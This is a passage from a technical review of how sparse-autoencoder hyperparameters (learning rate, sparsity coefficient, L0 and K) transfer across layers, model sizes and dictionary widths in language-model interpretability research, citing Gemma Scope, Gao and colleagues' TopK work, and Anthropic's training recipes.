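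Both readings fit the evidence if they apply to different hyperparameters. The bandwidth and the initial threshold are on the same scale as the activations, so fixing that scale removes the main reason to retune them. The coefficient also depends on how many features an activation contains and how strong they are, which no single divisor can equalise. The Pythia results give a rough measure of this, since dividing by the norm cut the spread on the residual stream from 4.9 to 2.2 but left the spread on MLP outputs at 2.1.

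The success of a shared learning rate shows only that the rate is good enough to train on. Llama Scope's rate is about 11 times Gemma Scope's, and each worked throughout its own model. The two projects used different kinds of SAE and different schedules, so they don't amount to a sweep. They also scaled their inputs differently. Llama Scope's inputs have a norm of about 64, so its SAEs must learn biases about 64 times larger than they would on unit-norm inputs like Gemma Scope's. Relative to the size of those biases, Llama Scope's learning rate is about a sixth of Gemma Scope's. Either the range of acceptable rates is wide, or at least one team used a rate some way from the best.

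Lieberum and colleagues call their bandwidth a good trade-off but don't claim that it is the best value at each layer. They don't report the individual sweep results, and neither Gemma paper compares the shared learning rate with one tuned locally. A direct test would train autoencoders at a few of the most dissimilar places, such as the first, middle and last layers at each site, with the learning rate and the bandwidth each raised and lowered threefold, and compare the full sparsity-fidelity curves. If the shared values are near-optimal, none of those changes should improve a curve by more than the variation between repeated runs.

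## Larger language models and wider dictionaries

A scaled-up SAE experiment can use a larger language model, which has more dimensions and probably more features, or a wider SAE. Many experiments change both at once. Researchers often set the SAE's width as a multiple of the model's number of dimensions, so a model with three times as many dimensions gets an SAE three times as wide. Hu, for example, used 16 latents per dimension. Wider SAEs also tend to get more training data. If the best λ or learning rate then shifts, any of these changes could be the cause.

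Keeping every setting the same doesn't separate them either. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) trained several kinds of SAE on the middle layer of Pythia-70M, then reused the settings on Gemma 2 2B, apart from a smaller batch for one design that needed more memory. The TopK SAEs kept 128 latents per token on both models. That is a quarter of Pythia-70M's 512 dimensions but less than 6% of Gemma 2 2B's 2,304, so the same K is a much tighter limit relative to the number of dimensions. Whether it is too tight depends on how many features a typical activation contains, which nobody knows for either model.

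### A learning rate that falls with width

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small and on a series of models with GPT-4's architecture and training setup, up to GPT-4 itself. They swept learning rates at small scales and extrapolated the trend to the largest SAEs.

One of the grids that Gao and colleagues published covers six widths from 2,048 to 65,536 latents and learning rates from about 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻³. The largest rate at which training still converges was proportional to 1/√M, where M is the width. Higher rates need less data as long as training converges. The widest SAEs in the grid needed 7.9 billion tokens to converge at the lowest rate and 2.0 billion at the highest.

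If a sweep at width M₀ gives a limit of η₀, the rule for another width is

$$\eta(M) = \eta_0\sqrt{\frac{M_0}{M}}.$$

If the learning rate limit is 8 × 10⁻⁴ at 16,384 latents, an SAE with four times as many latents can use half that rate. The last column of the table shows the result of reversing the rule, so that the rate rises with the number of latents.

| Width | Times wider | Limit under 1/√M | Limit under √M |
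|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 1 | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 65,536 | 4 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁻³ |
| 1,048,576 | 64 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.4 × 10⁻³ |
| 16,777,216 | 1,024 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.6 × 10⁻² |

*Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) misstates a scaling rule suggested by Gao and colleagues. It says the learning rate "scales like √n", where n is the number of latents, but in the original the rate scales like 1/√n. Ayonrinde's SAEs cover an eightfold range of widths, so anyone who tuned the rate on the narrowest and scaled it by √n would set the rate for the widest eight times too high. The error may only be in the write-up. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives the rule in its original direction.

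The rule describes the largest learning rate that converges, which isn't necessarily the best one. Gao and colleagues also found that the best rate for training to convergence is about a quarter of the best rate for reaching a low error on a fixed compute budget, so a rate tuned for one goal is a poor choice for the other, even at the same width. In an appendix, they fit power laws to the learning rate, the number of tokens and the error, averaged over several values of K. They warn that the individual fits are noisy, especially for GPT-4, because the learning-rate grid was coarse and the number of tokens depends on the learning rate.

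The number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as M^0.6 on GPT-2 small and M^0.65 on GPT-4. On the GPT-4 trend, an SAE 256 times wider needs about 37 times as many tokens. With K fixed, each latent is active on only about a seventh as many training tokens. Gao and colleagues point out that this trend must eventually break, since each latent would end up with almost no data. They lacked the resources to train their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, to convergence.

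Some settings needed attention only at large scale. Gao and colleagues needed gradient clipping to keep their GPT-4 runs stable at higher learning rates, but did not use it for their GPT-2 small runs. Adam's epsilon, the small constant in its denominator, also began to matter, because averaging gradients over batches of 131,072 tokens often made them so small that Adam's steps depended on the scale of the loss. Lowering epsilon to 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ fixed this, and they used even lower values for some of the largest runs.

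Other settings needed less careful tuning. Batch size had little effect on the error at convergence once the optimiser settings suited it. In theory, the learning rate for the bias that the SAE subtracts from its input should be proportional to the activation norm, but in practice a very wide range of learning rates worked about equally well. The slow-bias problem derived earlier therefore looks less serious.

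### Trading width against K

Gao and colleagues fitted a joint law for the FVU of SAEs on GPT-4. Rearranged to show the power of M, it is

$$L(M,K) = e^{-0.50}\,K^{0.26}\,M^{-0.017-0.042\ln K} + e^{-1.32}\,K^{-0.085}.$$

The first term shrinks as the SAE gets wider. The second does not depend on width, so it is the error that would remain in an infinitely wide SAE. Two values of K give these figures:

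| K | FVU at 16,384 latents | FVU at 131,072 latents | FVU at infinite width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

At K = 32, making the SAE eight times wider lowers the error about as much as quadrupling K at the original width. Width also helps more when K is larger, since the exponent of M is −0.16 at K = 32 and −0.22 at K = 128. A wider SAE therefore needs a smaller K to reach the same error. The law holds only while K is small compared with the number of dimensions, because reconstruction becomes trivial as K approaches that number.

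In the same project, Gao and colleagues ran an unusually clean test of the effect of language model size. They held K at 32 and trained SAEs of several widths on activations from the same relative depth in members of the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spans about six orders of magnitude. In larger models, SAEs had to be wider to reach the same error, and each increase in width helped less.

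Width therefore doesn't transfer from a small model to a large one if the aim is equal FVU. Activation size can't be the reason, because Gao and colleagues scale every input to a norm of 1. Larger models may represent more features in total, which would require more latents, or more features on each token, which would make K = 32 too small. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because K never changed.

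### Settings for Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic increased both model size and dictionary width when it moved from one-layer models to Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model of undisclosed size. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the model's middle-layer residual stream, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. They scaled the activations in Anthropic's usual way and set λ to 5.

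They used the training loss to measure quality because, at λ = 5, SAEs with a low loss tended to have interpretable latents, better L0 and fewer dead latents. They could then use the loss to decide how to allocate compute, which is roughly proportional to width times the number of training steps. They swept both while holding the learning rate and batch size fixed, and found the combination with the lowest loss for each amount of compute. The best width and the best number of steps both grew approximately as power laws in compute, with width growing somewhat faster.

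They swept the learning rate only after that, using the best combination for each of several compute budgets. The best rate fell roughly as a power law in compute, so they extrapolated the trend to the larger runs. They then swept a narrow range around the predicted value and chose the rate with the lowest loss.

Gao and colleagues also found that the best learning rate falls, but the two trends are not directly comparable. More compute here means both a wider SAE and a longer run, and either could favour a lower rate. The first sweep also used a single fixed rate. If the best rate falls with compute, that rate suited some budgets better than others, which could have distorted the estimate of how to divide compute between width and steps.

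This procedure can't choose λ, because lowering λ lowers the loss automatically. Templeton and colleagues say they have little confidence that their measure is optimal, and that other coefficients might give a better one. They used a λ of 5, which Anthropic also suggested for much smaller models. All three SAEs had an L0 below 300, but that bound is too loose to show whether λ produced the same sparsity as in the smaller models.

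The share of dead latents rose steeply with width:

| Width | Dead latents | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

Most of the 34 million latents were dead, so a 32-fold increase in width brought only about 11 times as many live ones. By contrast, only 7% of latents were dead in Gao and colleagues' SAE with 16 million latents, mainly because its encoder started out aligned with the decoder and an extra loss term trained dead latents on the remaining error. The best width for a given budget might well be different with a method that keeps more latents alive.

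Gao and colleagues also question whether an SAE's width should be chosen to minimise loss for a given compute budget. That goal makes sense for a language model, because its users want its predictions, but an SAE is trained for its latents, and a wider SAE reaches a lower error more easily whether or not its latents are better. They call this way of choosing a width "arguably unprincipled", though they used it for some of their own runs. They suggest a training length between the compute-optimal one and full convergence.

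### The same λ at different widths

λ seems to transfer better across widths than across layers. Lieberum and colleagues trained a series of SAEs on the residual stream at one middle layer each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, doubling the width from 16,384 to 524,288 latents and using the same values of λ at each width. On the 9B model, the SAEs with λ = 6 × 10⁻⁴ all had an L0 of about 50. The wider ones also reconstructed better at a given L0.

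The L0 penalty helps explain this, since adding latents changes which directions are available but not λ, the penalty for each active latent. If L0 stays at 50 while the width grows 32-fold, the average latent must activate less often, falling from about one token in 330 to about one in 10,500. The frequency plots show this shift, although a cluster of very frequently active latents remains at every width.

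SAEs with the same L0 can have latents of different quality. A latent in a narrow SAE can split into several specialised ones in a wider SAE, and Lieberum and colleagues think it plausible that the sparsity penalty encourages wide SAEs to learn common combinations of features instead of new ones. The narrowest SAEs in Gemma Scope trained on 4 billion tokens and the others in this range on 8 billion, so some of the benefit of the first doubling in width may come from the extra data. The learning rate was the same at every width, which is compatible with a 1/√M limit if that rate is low enough for the widest SAE.

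Early work gave a different impression because of how the code computed the penalty. A team replicating one of the first sparse-coding projects trained SAEs of many widths on a six-layer transformer with a 32-dimensional residual stream. Previous plots of width against the L1 coefficient had shown diagonal bands of similar results, as if a wider SAE needed a proportionally larger coefficient. The team found that the code divided the L1 term by the number of latents:

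$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{M}\|f\|_1.$$

With this loss, widening an SAE from 512 to 4,096 latents cuts the penalty on each active latent to an eighth, so λ has to be eight times larger to compensate. After the team removed the division, the bands lined up with fixed values of λ, and one value worked across a broad range of widths.

Code that averages the error over the n dimensions of the activation as well, as in the codebases Marks examined, behaves differently again:

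$$\frac{1}{n}\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{M}\|f\|_1 = \frac{1}{n}\left(\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \frac{\lambda n}{M}\|f\|_1\right).$$

The effective coefficient is now λn/M. With 16 latents per dimension, it is λ/16 for every model, so the two averages cancel when the model and the SAE grow together. If only the SAE grows, the penalty weakens. In such code, the averaging alone could make λ appear to transfer across model sizes but not across SAE widths.

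### Transcoders on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B

How two methods compare can also change with model size. Transcoders, which also appear in Llama Scope, are SAE-like networks that can replace a whole MLP sublayer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders and MLP-output SAEs on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, with several values of λ for each. Transcoders matched or beat SAEs on the trade-off between L0 and the model's loss, and the gap seemed to widen on the larger models.

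Lieberum and colleagues found the opposite on Gemma 2 2B. At the same L0, their transcoders raised the model's loss more than their MLP-output SAEs did. They give four possible reasons:

- Transcoders may not scale as well as SAEs to larger models or to newer architectures. Gemma 2 has gated MLPs, unlike GPT-2 small.
- JumpReLU may improve SAEs more than it improves transcoders.
- There may be an error in their own transcoder code or in the SAE code of Dunefsky and colleagues.
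- Other training details may favour SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues used a low learning rate, for example, but neither resampling nor an architecture that prevents dead latents.

Model size alone doesn't explain the conflicting results well, because the transcoders' lead in the first comparison seemed to grow with size up to 1.4 billion parameters. Gated MLPs could still matter, but I think training details are a more likely explanation, because in each project the winning method was the one whose settings the team had tuned. Dunefsky and colleagues chose their learning rate in a sweep on transcoders alone and used it for both methods, and they acknowledge that it may not have been optimal for SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues trained their transcoders the same way as their MLP SAEs, except that they dropped the bias subtracted from the input and did not initialize the encoder as a copy of the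 decoder.

The bandwidth of 0.001, in particular, may have been too wide or too narrow for some transcoders, because it was chosen for SAEs that reconstruct vectors with a norm of about 1. Lieberum and colleagues divided each transcoder's inputs and targets by the typical size of the inputs, so the inputs had a norm of 1 but the targets could have a different one. Decoder directions have length 1, so latent activations take their scale from the targets. Sweeping the learning rate and bandwidth separately for each method on Gemma 2 2B would show how much of the reversal comes from tuning.

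### Maximal update parameterisation

Maximal update parameterisation (μP) is a more systematic method for carrying a learning rate to a larger size, used in ordinary neural networks. A hidden unit adds up contributions from every unit in the layer below. One Adam step changes each incoming weight by roughly the learning rate, and these changes tend to push the sum in the same direction, so the same step moves the sum about twice as far in a layer twice as wide. To compensate, μP keeps the tuned base rate fixed and divides it, in hidden layers, by the factor by which the width has grown. A network four times as wide as the one used for tuning therefore gets a quarter of the learning rate in those layers. μP also rescales the initial weights and the output to match. *Sparse maximal update parameterization* (Dey, Bergsma and Hestness, 2024) summarises these rules. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer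 Under μP* (Hayou, 2026) proves for linear networks that the best base rate under μP approaches a non-zero constant as width grows, which is not the case under the standard parameterisation.

Even in language models, μP solves only part of the problem. In the experiments in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), the learning rate transferred across widths, but longer runs still worked better with a lower peak rate. Wider SAEs usually train for longer, so they would also need a correction for training length. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* reports that μP's assumption about how updates align with a layer's inputs holds only briefly at the start of practical training.

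A personal blog post, *Applying μTransfer to Scale Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), proposes μP rules for the initial weights and learning rates of a JumpReLU SAE as it gets wider. No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested such rules on SAEs. The closest related work covers other models in which only some units are active at a time. *μ-Parameterization for Mixture of Experts* (2025) extends μP to language models that send each token to a few of many subnetworks, and finds that the best learning rate transfers across model widths. In *LpWM* (2026), which studies sparse representations in models that predict how an environment changes, the best learning rate usually transferred across widths. The method of Dey and colleagues is for networks with many weights fixed at zero, not for sparse latents.

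Gao and colleagues found a limit on the learning rate proportional to 1/√M, which the standard argument for μP doesn't predict. As an SAE widens, each latent's encoder still has n inputs, and the decoder adds up only the active latents. With K fixed, neither sum gets longer, so by that argument the learning rate could stay the same. Gradient noise is one possible explanation for the limit. With their batch size and K = 32, the average latent is active on 64 tokens per batch in an SAE with 65,536 latents, but only once every four batches in one with 16 million.

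With a larger studied model, the encoder does sum over more terms, one for each of the n dimensions of the model's activations. An encoder direction of length one has entries of about 1/√n, so a full Adam step at learning rate η produces a relative change of about η√n. At the same learning rate, this change is only 2.3 times larger for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, than for GPT-2 small, which has 768. This may be part of why a single learning rate could work for Gemma 3 models of such different sizes.

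## Training methods that fix the number of active latents

Researchers who tune λ are usually searching for the value that produces a particular L0. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) report the results of one such search in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on the residual streams of two models and adjusted λ until L0 was about 16, 32 or 64.

| L0 | λ for GPT-2 small, layer 8 | λ for Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | Ratio |
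|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 5 |
| 32 | 0.0018 | 0.005 | 2.8 |
| 64 | 0.0008 | 0.001 | 1.25 |

Reducing L0 from 64 to 16 required a sparsity coefficient five times as large on GPT-2 small and 20 times as large on Gemma 2 2B. Rescaling the inputs could not have made one list of coefficients work for both models, because if they differed only in activation size, the ratio between their coefficients would be the same at every L0. Several newer methods let the user set L0 directly, which avoids the search for a coefficient.

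### Keeping the K largest latents

A TopK SAE computes a value for every latent, keeps the K largest, sets the rest to zero and decodes the result. Its loss has no sparsity penalty. It contains the squared error and, usually, an auxiliary term that keeps latents from dying:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|e\|^2 + w\,\|e-\hat{e}\|^2, \qquad e = x-\hat{x}.$$

Here $\hat{e}$ is a reconstruction of the remaining error that uses only dead latents, and the weight w is usually 1/32. If the input activations become ten times larger, the latents keep their order, so the SAE selects the same ones. Both terms of the loss grow by a factor of 100, so neither K nor w has to change. Shrinkage also disappears, because the loss does not penalize large latent activations.

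TopK gives every token the same number of latents, however much information its activation carries. BatchTopK, the method that Bussmann and colleagues introduced, ranks the latent values of a whole batch of B tokens together and keeps the B × K largest. A batch of three tokens with four latents and K = 2 shows the difference:

| Token | Latent values | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
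| A | 9.0, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 | 9.0, 0.5 | 9.0 |
| B | 5.0, 4.5, 4.0, 1.0 | 5.0, 4.5 | 5.0, 4.5, 4.0 |
| C | 6.0, 3.0, 0.8, 0.3 | 6.0, 3.0 | 6.0, 3.0 |

*Priors in Time* (2025) shows that TopK amounts to a separate λ for each token, and BatchTopK to one λ for the whole batch. If the latent directions in the example are orthogonal, a latent stays active under an L0 penalty when its squared value exceeds λ. Reproducing TopK's selection then requires a λ between 0.16 and 0.25 for token A and between 16 and 20.25 for token B. Any λ between 1 and 9 reproduces BatchTopK's selection on all three tokens. Both methods therefore still have an implicit λ, but training sets it anew on each batch, at whatever layer or site the SAE reads.

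A trained SAE has to work on one token at a time, so BatchTopK can no longer use a batch to choose which latents stay active. Bussmann and colleagues instead average the smallest value kept in each batch (3.0 in the example) over many batches and use the result as a fixed threshold. As with a JumpReLU threshold, whether a latent passes it depends on the size of the model's activations, so the same SAE would probably activate more latents on a fine-tuned model whose activation vectors are longer.

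At equal average L0, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. With BatchTopK, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80, and the start-of-text tokens formed a separate peak at the low end. BatchTopK also did better than JumpReLU on GPT-2 small. On Gemma 2 2B, it had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU, but its increase in the model's loss was smaller only at an L0 of 16.

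Switching to a threshold after training can leave too few latents active. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B. In these networks, a latent that reads one layer's MLP input can contribute to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. When thresholds replaced the ranking in their BatchTopK version, the number of active latents per token, summed over 36 layers, fell from 360 to 289, and FVU rose from 27.0% to 29.0%. They had estimated each latent's threshold from the batches in which it was active. Because latents tend to be active in bursts, this made the thresholds too high, especially for rare latents. Bussmann and colleagues use one threshold for the whole SAE, which should reduce this bias.

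### A penalty with a target

JumpReLU SAEs have no K to set, but a suitable penalty can steer them towards a target L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues replaced the L0 penalty with

$$\lambda\left(\frac{\|f\|_0}{L_0^*}-1\right)^2,$$

where $L_0^*$ is the target. With λ = 1 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the SAEs finished close to their targets and had a similar sparsity-fidelity curve to SAEs with the ordinary penalty. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues used a variant:

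$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^*}\left(\|f\|_0-L_0^*\right)^2.$$

Writing ℓ for the number of active latents, the slope of this penalty is

$$4\lambda\left(\frac{\ell}{L_0^*}-1\right).$$

An ordinary L0 penalty has a slope of λ everywhere. McDougall and colleagues write that the two penalties have roughly the same slope when L0 is twice the target, but the slope of their printed formula is 4λ at that point and λ at 1.25 times the target. A factor of $1/(2L_0^*)$ would match their description. Zhuo and colleagues also print $2/L_0^*$ when they reuse the penalty, so the mistake is more likely in the description than in the formula. The two versions differ by a factor of four, so reusing a value of λ requires checking which one the code contains.

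The factor does make λ easier to share between targets. With it, the penalty's slope depends only on the ratio of L0 to its target, so a 25% overshoot gives the same slope per latent at a target of 10 as at 150. In the earlier version, the slope at a given percentage overshoot is inversely proportional to the target.

Neither version hits its target exactly. Training settles where the penalty's slope equals the reduction in squared error from one more latent. That reduction is positive whenever an extra latent is useful, so L0 ends up above the target. The overshoot is easy to estimate for the earlier version. At a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues' SAEs had an L0 of about 50 with an ordinary coefficient of 6 × 10⁻⁴. With λ = 1 and a target of 50, the squared penalty reaches the same slope at an L0 of 50.75. At a layer where an extra latent reduces the error ten times as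 much, L0 would settle at 57.5. The two layers would need ordinary coefficients that differ tenfold, but with the squared penalty their L0s differ by only 13%.

With a weaker λ, L0 can finish much further from the target. Zhuo and colleagues trained a JumpReLU transcoder with a target L0 of 360 and a λ of 5, and L0 stalled at 452. By the formula, the slope there is 5.1. Getting within 5% of the target would have taken a λ at least five times larger, but they found that many latents die if L0 falls too fast. They had to tune λ over repeated runs, and 41% of the latents still died, compared with about 3% in their TopK versions. Setting a target removes most of λ's influence on the final L0, but λ still affects the course of training.

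The squared penalty can also push every token towards the same number of active latents, which BatchTopK avoids. This happens if the code applies the penalty to each token, as both papers print it. For example, if the target is 50 and two tokens have 20 and 80 active latents, each incurs a penalty of 36λ even though their average is exactly on target. Averaging L0 over the batch before applying the penalty avoids this.

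*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses artificial data with known features, keeps the ordinary penalty and adjusts λ during training so that SAE designs can be compared at precisely matched L0. A controller tracks a smoothed estimate of L0 and multiplies λ by a factor that depends on the gap between this estimate and the target. The squared penalty keeps pushing L0 down only while L0 is above the target. This integral controller accumulates past errors, so it can hold λ at the required value after L0 has reached the target.

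### Slow thresholds and Anthropic's recipe

A coefficient can also appear to have no effect because training hasn't run long enough. David Chanin found that the original version of JumpReLU training needed about 2 billion tokens. For roughly the first billion, L0 barely fell and raising the coefficient seemed to do nothing. Chanin never got this version to work on a toy model.

The original settings make such a delay plausible. The sparsity penalty acts only on the thresholds, which start at 0.001, and training adjusts their logarithms. With λ at 6 × 10⁻⁴, the threshold for a latent on its own should end near √λ, or 0.024, so its logarithm has to rise by 3.2. At a learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵, that takes about 46,000 full-size steps in the right direction, or 190 million tokens at 4,096 per batch. Real progress is slower because only a few per cent of tokens fall within the bandwidth, which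 makes the steps noisy. Bussmann and colleagues used a learning rate four times higher and reached an L0 of 16 within 1 billion tokens, which fits this explanation. In a short sweep at a new layer, λ could easily appear to have no effect because the thresholds have not moved far enough.

In January 2025, Anthropic described a different way of training JumpReLU SAEs. The sparsity penalty in this method also trains the encoder, so L0 can fall before the thresholds adjust.

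| Part of the recipe | Choice |
|---|---|
| Input scaling | Mean norm of √n |
| Initial decoder weights | Uniform between −1/√n and 1/√n |
| Initial encoder weights | The decoder's, transposed and multiplied by n/M |
| Initial encoder biases | About 10,000 latents active on each token |
| Sparsity penalty | λ times the sum of tanh(4f) over latents, with f scaled by decoder length |
| Extra penalty on inactive latents | Weight of 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
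| Bandwidth | 2 |
| Sparsity schedule | λ rises from 0 throughout training |
| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁴ by default, falling to 0 over the last fifth |
| Batch size | 32,768 |

The extra penalty is proportional to how far a latent is below its threshold. It gives every inactive latent a small push towards becoming active, which Anthropic found extremely helpful against dead latents. The suggested values of λ are around 10 in one part of the text, but the default is 20 in another.

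Anthropic scales the inputs so that one λ means the same thing for transformers of different sizes. But as with the L1 coefficients discussed earlier, a single feature in a wider model can stay active with a smaller share of the input norm.

Anthropic offers these choices as a starting point and says it has not extensively ablated them, so it is unclear which of them matter or which would need retuning elsewhere. Chanin found that the recipe behaved much like ordinary L1 training. L0 responded to the coefficient, training took far fewer tokens, and the recipe worked on toy models. This is one user's experience, but it concerns the problem that makes λ hard to tune.

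Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that a wide range of coefficients gave an L0 close to 11 on artificial data with 11 active features per token. If language models behaved the same way, a copied λ would only have to fall within a broad range to give roughly the right L0. However, the true L0 of a language model is unknown, so the L0 that a copied λ gives can't be checked against it.

### One K at every layer

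With TopK, the simplest form of transfer is to use the same K throughout a model. A 2026 community release, the *SmolLM2-135M Layer-Complete Top-K SAE Suite*, used K = 50 and otherwise identical settings for all 30 layers of a small language model. No latents died, but the variance explained ranged from 98.9% at layer 11 to 87.3% at layer 29.

These figures are weak evidence about depth. Training stopped automatically when progress levelled off, after 2,001 to 5,000 steps, and according to the model card, the SAEs for layers 27 to 29 were still improving. The variance explained also jumps from 94.0% to 98.9% between layers 10 and 11. A dominant direction that appears in the residual stream at that depth could cause such a jump, as in Delisle and Tan's results, even if the SAE represents the other directions no better.

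In a more controlled comparison, Zhuo and colleagues first used 10 active latents per token in every layer of their transcoder. FVU was between 5% and 12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and below 4% in the last layer. They then ranked the latents of all 36 layers together for each token and kept the top 360, so the total stayed the same but the number in each layer could vary. Layer 16 received the most latents, 14.4 on average, and layer 36 the fewest, 0.9.

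Despite this sixteenfold range, the learned allocation lowered the average FVU only from 27.6% with an equal split to 27.1%. Reconstruction improved in 27 layers and got worse in the last nine. Cross-layer transcoders are a special case because early latents, unlike late ones, can help reconstruct every later layer. McDougall and colleagues also saw the allocation rise through the network and drop near the end in their multi-layer models, which similarly work across layers.

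Ranking all layers together is equivalent to using one λ for the whole network, by the same reasoning as for BatchTopK. The argument extends to separate SAEs with normalised inputs and an L0 penalty. For a fixed total number of active latents, total error is lowest when one more latent would reduce error equally at every layer, and a shared λ produces this allocation. By this argument, the unequal L0 values that a fixed λ produces are efficient, and a fixed K wastes latents at some layers. But the argument assumes that lower squared error is the goal, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results are evidence against that assumption.

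### The cost of a wrong L0

When an SAE's L0 is too low, latents that mix features can reconstruct better than latents that match the correct features. For example, consider two orthogonal features and an SAE that may activate one latent per token. Feature 1 appears alone on 40% of tokens and together with feature 2 on another 40%, always at strength 1. A latent that points exactly along feature 1 has no error when feature 1 appears alone and an error of 1 when both features appear, for an average of 0.40 over all tokens. Tilting the latent towards feature 2, in proportions of 0.6 to 0.4, changes these errors to 0.31 and 0.08 and lowers the average to 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove in general that, when some tokens have more active features than K allows, training moves a TopK SAE away from the correct features even if it starts with them.

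Too high an L0 also mixes features, but in their toy experiments it left many latents correct, whereas too low an L0 damaged all of them. The results also depended on the starting L0. When the true L0 was 11, an SAE that started at 20 and decreased to 11 learned the right features, while one that started at 2 and increased never fully recovered. This supports schedules that start with many active latents. Anthropic's recipe starts with about 10,000, and Zhuo and colleagues reduced their total from 3,600 to 360 over the first quarter of training.

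To look for the right L0 in a language model, where the true features are unknown, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how similar the decoder directions $d_i$ are to one another:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|\cos(d_i,d_j)\right|.$$

If many latents have absorbed parts of the same feature, their directions overlap and this average rises. In the toy models, it was lowest at the true L0. On language models, the team also used sparse probing, which tests whether simple classifiers can recognise known concepts from a few latents, on more than 100 tasks.

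| Model and layer | L0 that both measures favour |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 5 | About 200 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 200 to 250 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, layer 7 | About 200 |

The agreement is surprising because L0 varies so much between layers when λ is fixed, and it could mean that one L0 suits a whole model. But the evidence is thin, since the team swept only a few layers to limit compute. At layer 5 of Gemma, $c_{\text{dec}}$ is also nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so the team trusts it more for ruling out values that are clearly too low than for identifying the best one. The sweeps could easily have missed a modest difference between layers.

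The right L0 probably depends on width. In a toy model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE with only 25 latents did best at an L0 near 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features that were active at once. A K tuned on a narrow SAE may therefore be too low for a wide one. The right L0 can also differ between latents of the same SAE. At an L0 of 750 on layer 12 of Gemma, some latents seemed to be active too often and others too rarely. JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent, which may explain why it did better than BatchTopK at sparse probing when L0 was high.

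Gemma Scope 2 lets users choose among SAEs with different L0 values. For each of the five model sizes, McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs with L0 targets of 10 and 100 at every layer, and of 10, 50 and 150 at four selected layers. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* labels these SAEs small (L0 of 10 to 20), medium (30 to 60) or big (90 to 150). The medium range extends below its target of 50, which the quadratic penalty alone would not cause. An additional penalty on very frequently active latents may have pushed L0 down.

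Google DeepMind recommends medium SAEs for most work on individual features, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results support an L0 several times higher. The two used different models, and Gemma Scope 2 also trained with a loss intended to reduce one kind of feature mixing, so an L0 of 200 may not be right for Gemma 3. However, McDougall and colleagues found that a higher L0 improved reconstruction on Gemma 3 1B and had little effect on automated interpretability scores. The big SAEs seem the safer choice unless a task needs very few active latents.

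### Choosing L0 automatically

*SoftSAE* (2026) replaces the fixed K with a differentiable selection step, so the SAE can learn how many latents to use for each input. Like BatchTopK, it handles variation between tokens. An earlier method by Lee and colleagues adds latents until the reconstruction is about as long as the input. According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, this method still has a loss setting that may influence L0, and it tends to produce a much higher L0 than most researchers consider practical.

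Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to minimise $c_{\text{dec}}$ directly during training. Their procedure starts with a high L0, changes it slightly every 100 steps, and estimates from the response of $c_{\text{dec}}$ whether to raise or lower L0. A small bias towards lower values keeps L0 moving where $c_{\text{dec}}$ is flat. The procedure worked very well on toy models. On language models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ responded slowly and noisily, so the search could easily overshoot into the range of L0 that does permanent damage. Getting it to work took a lot of tuning of the starting L0, the bias, the search's own learning rate and the limits on each change.

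## What published work said about tuning, and when

Even methods that choose L0 automatically have other settings, so anyone who trains an SAE depends on what earlier teams wrote about the values they tried. The table covers eight works, roughly in order of publication. The last column shows where each work discusses sensitivity, meaning how much results depend on the settings or whether the settings would need to change elsewhere.

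| Work | Where the team tuned settings | Where it used them | Values by layer | Where it discusses sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia models | Residual stream at every layer, some MLP layers | One λ for the main comparison | Main text for sites, appendix for λ |
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer model | The same model | Only one layer | Appendix |
| Bloom | Not given | 12 layers of GPT-2 small | One λ, with L0 for each layer | Main text |
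| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | Learning rate on a one-layer model, λ at each place | Five layers of Pythia-2.8B, four of Gemma-7B | Yes, for every listed run | Forum comment and appendix |
| Dunefsky and colleagues | Learning rate on transcoders | Transcoders and SAEs on three models | Several λ for each model | Appendix |
| Gao and colleagues | Small-scale sweeps, then extrapolation | SAEs on models up to GPT-4 | Main runs at one depth per model | Appendix |
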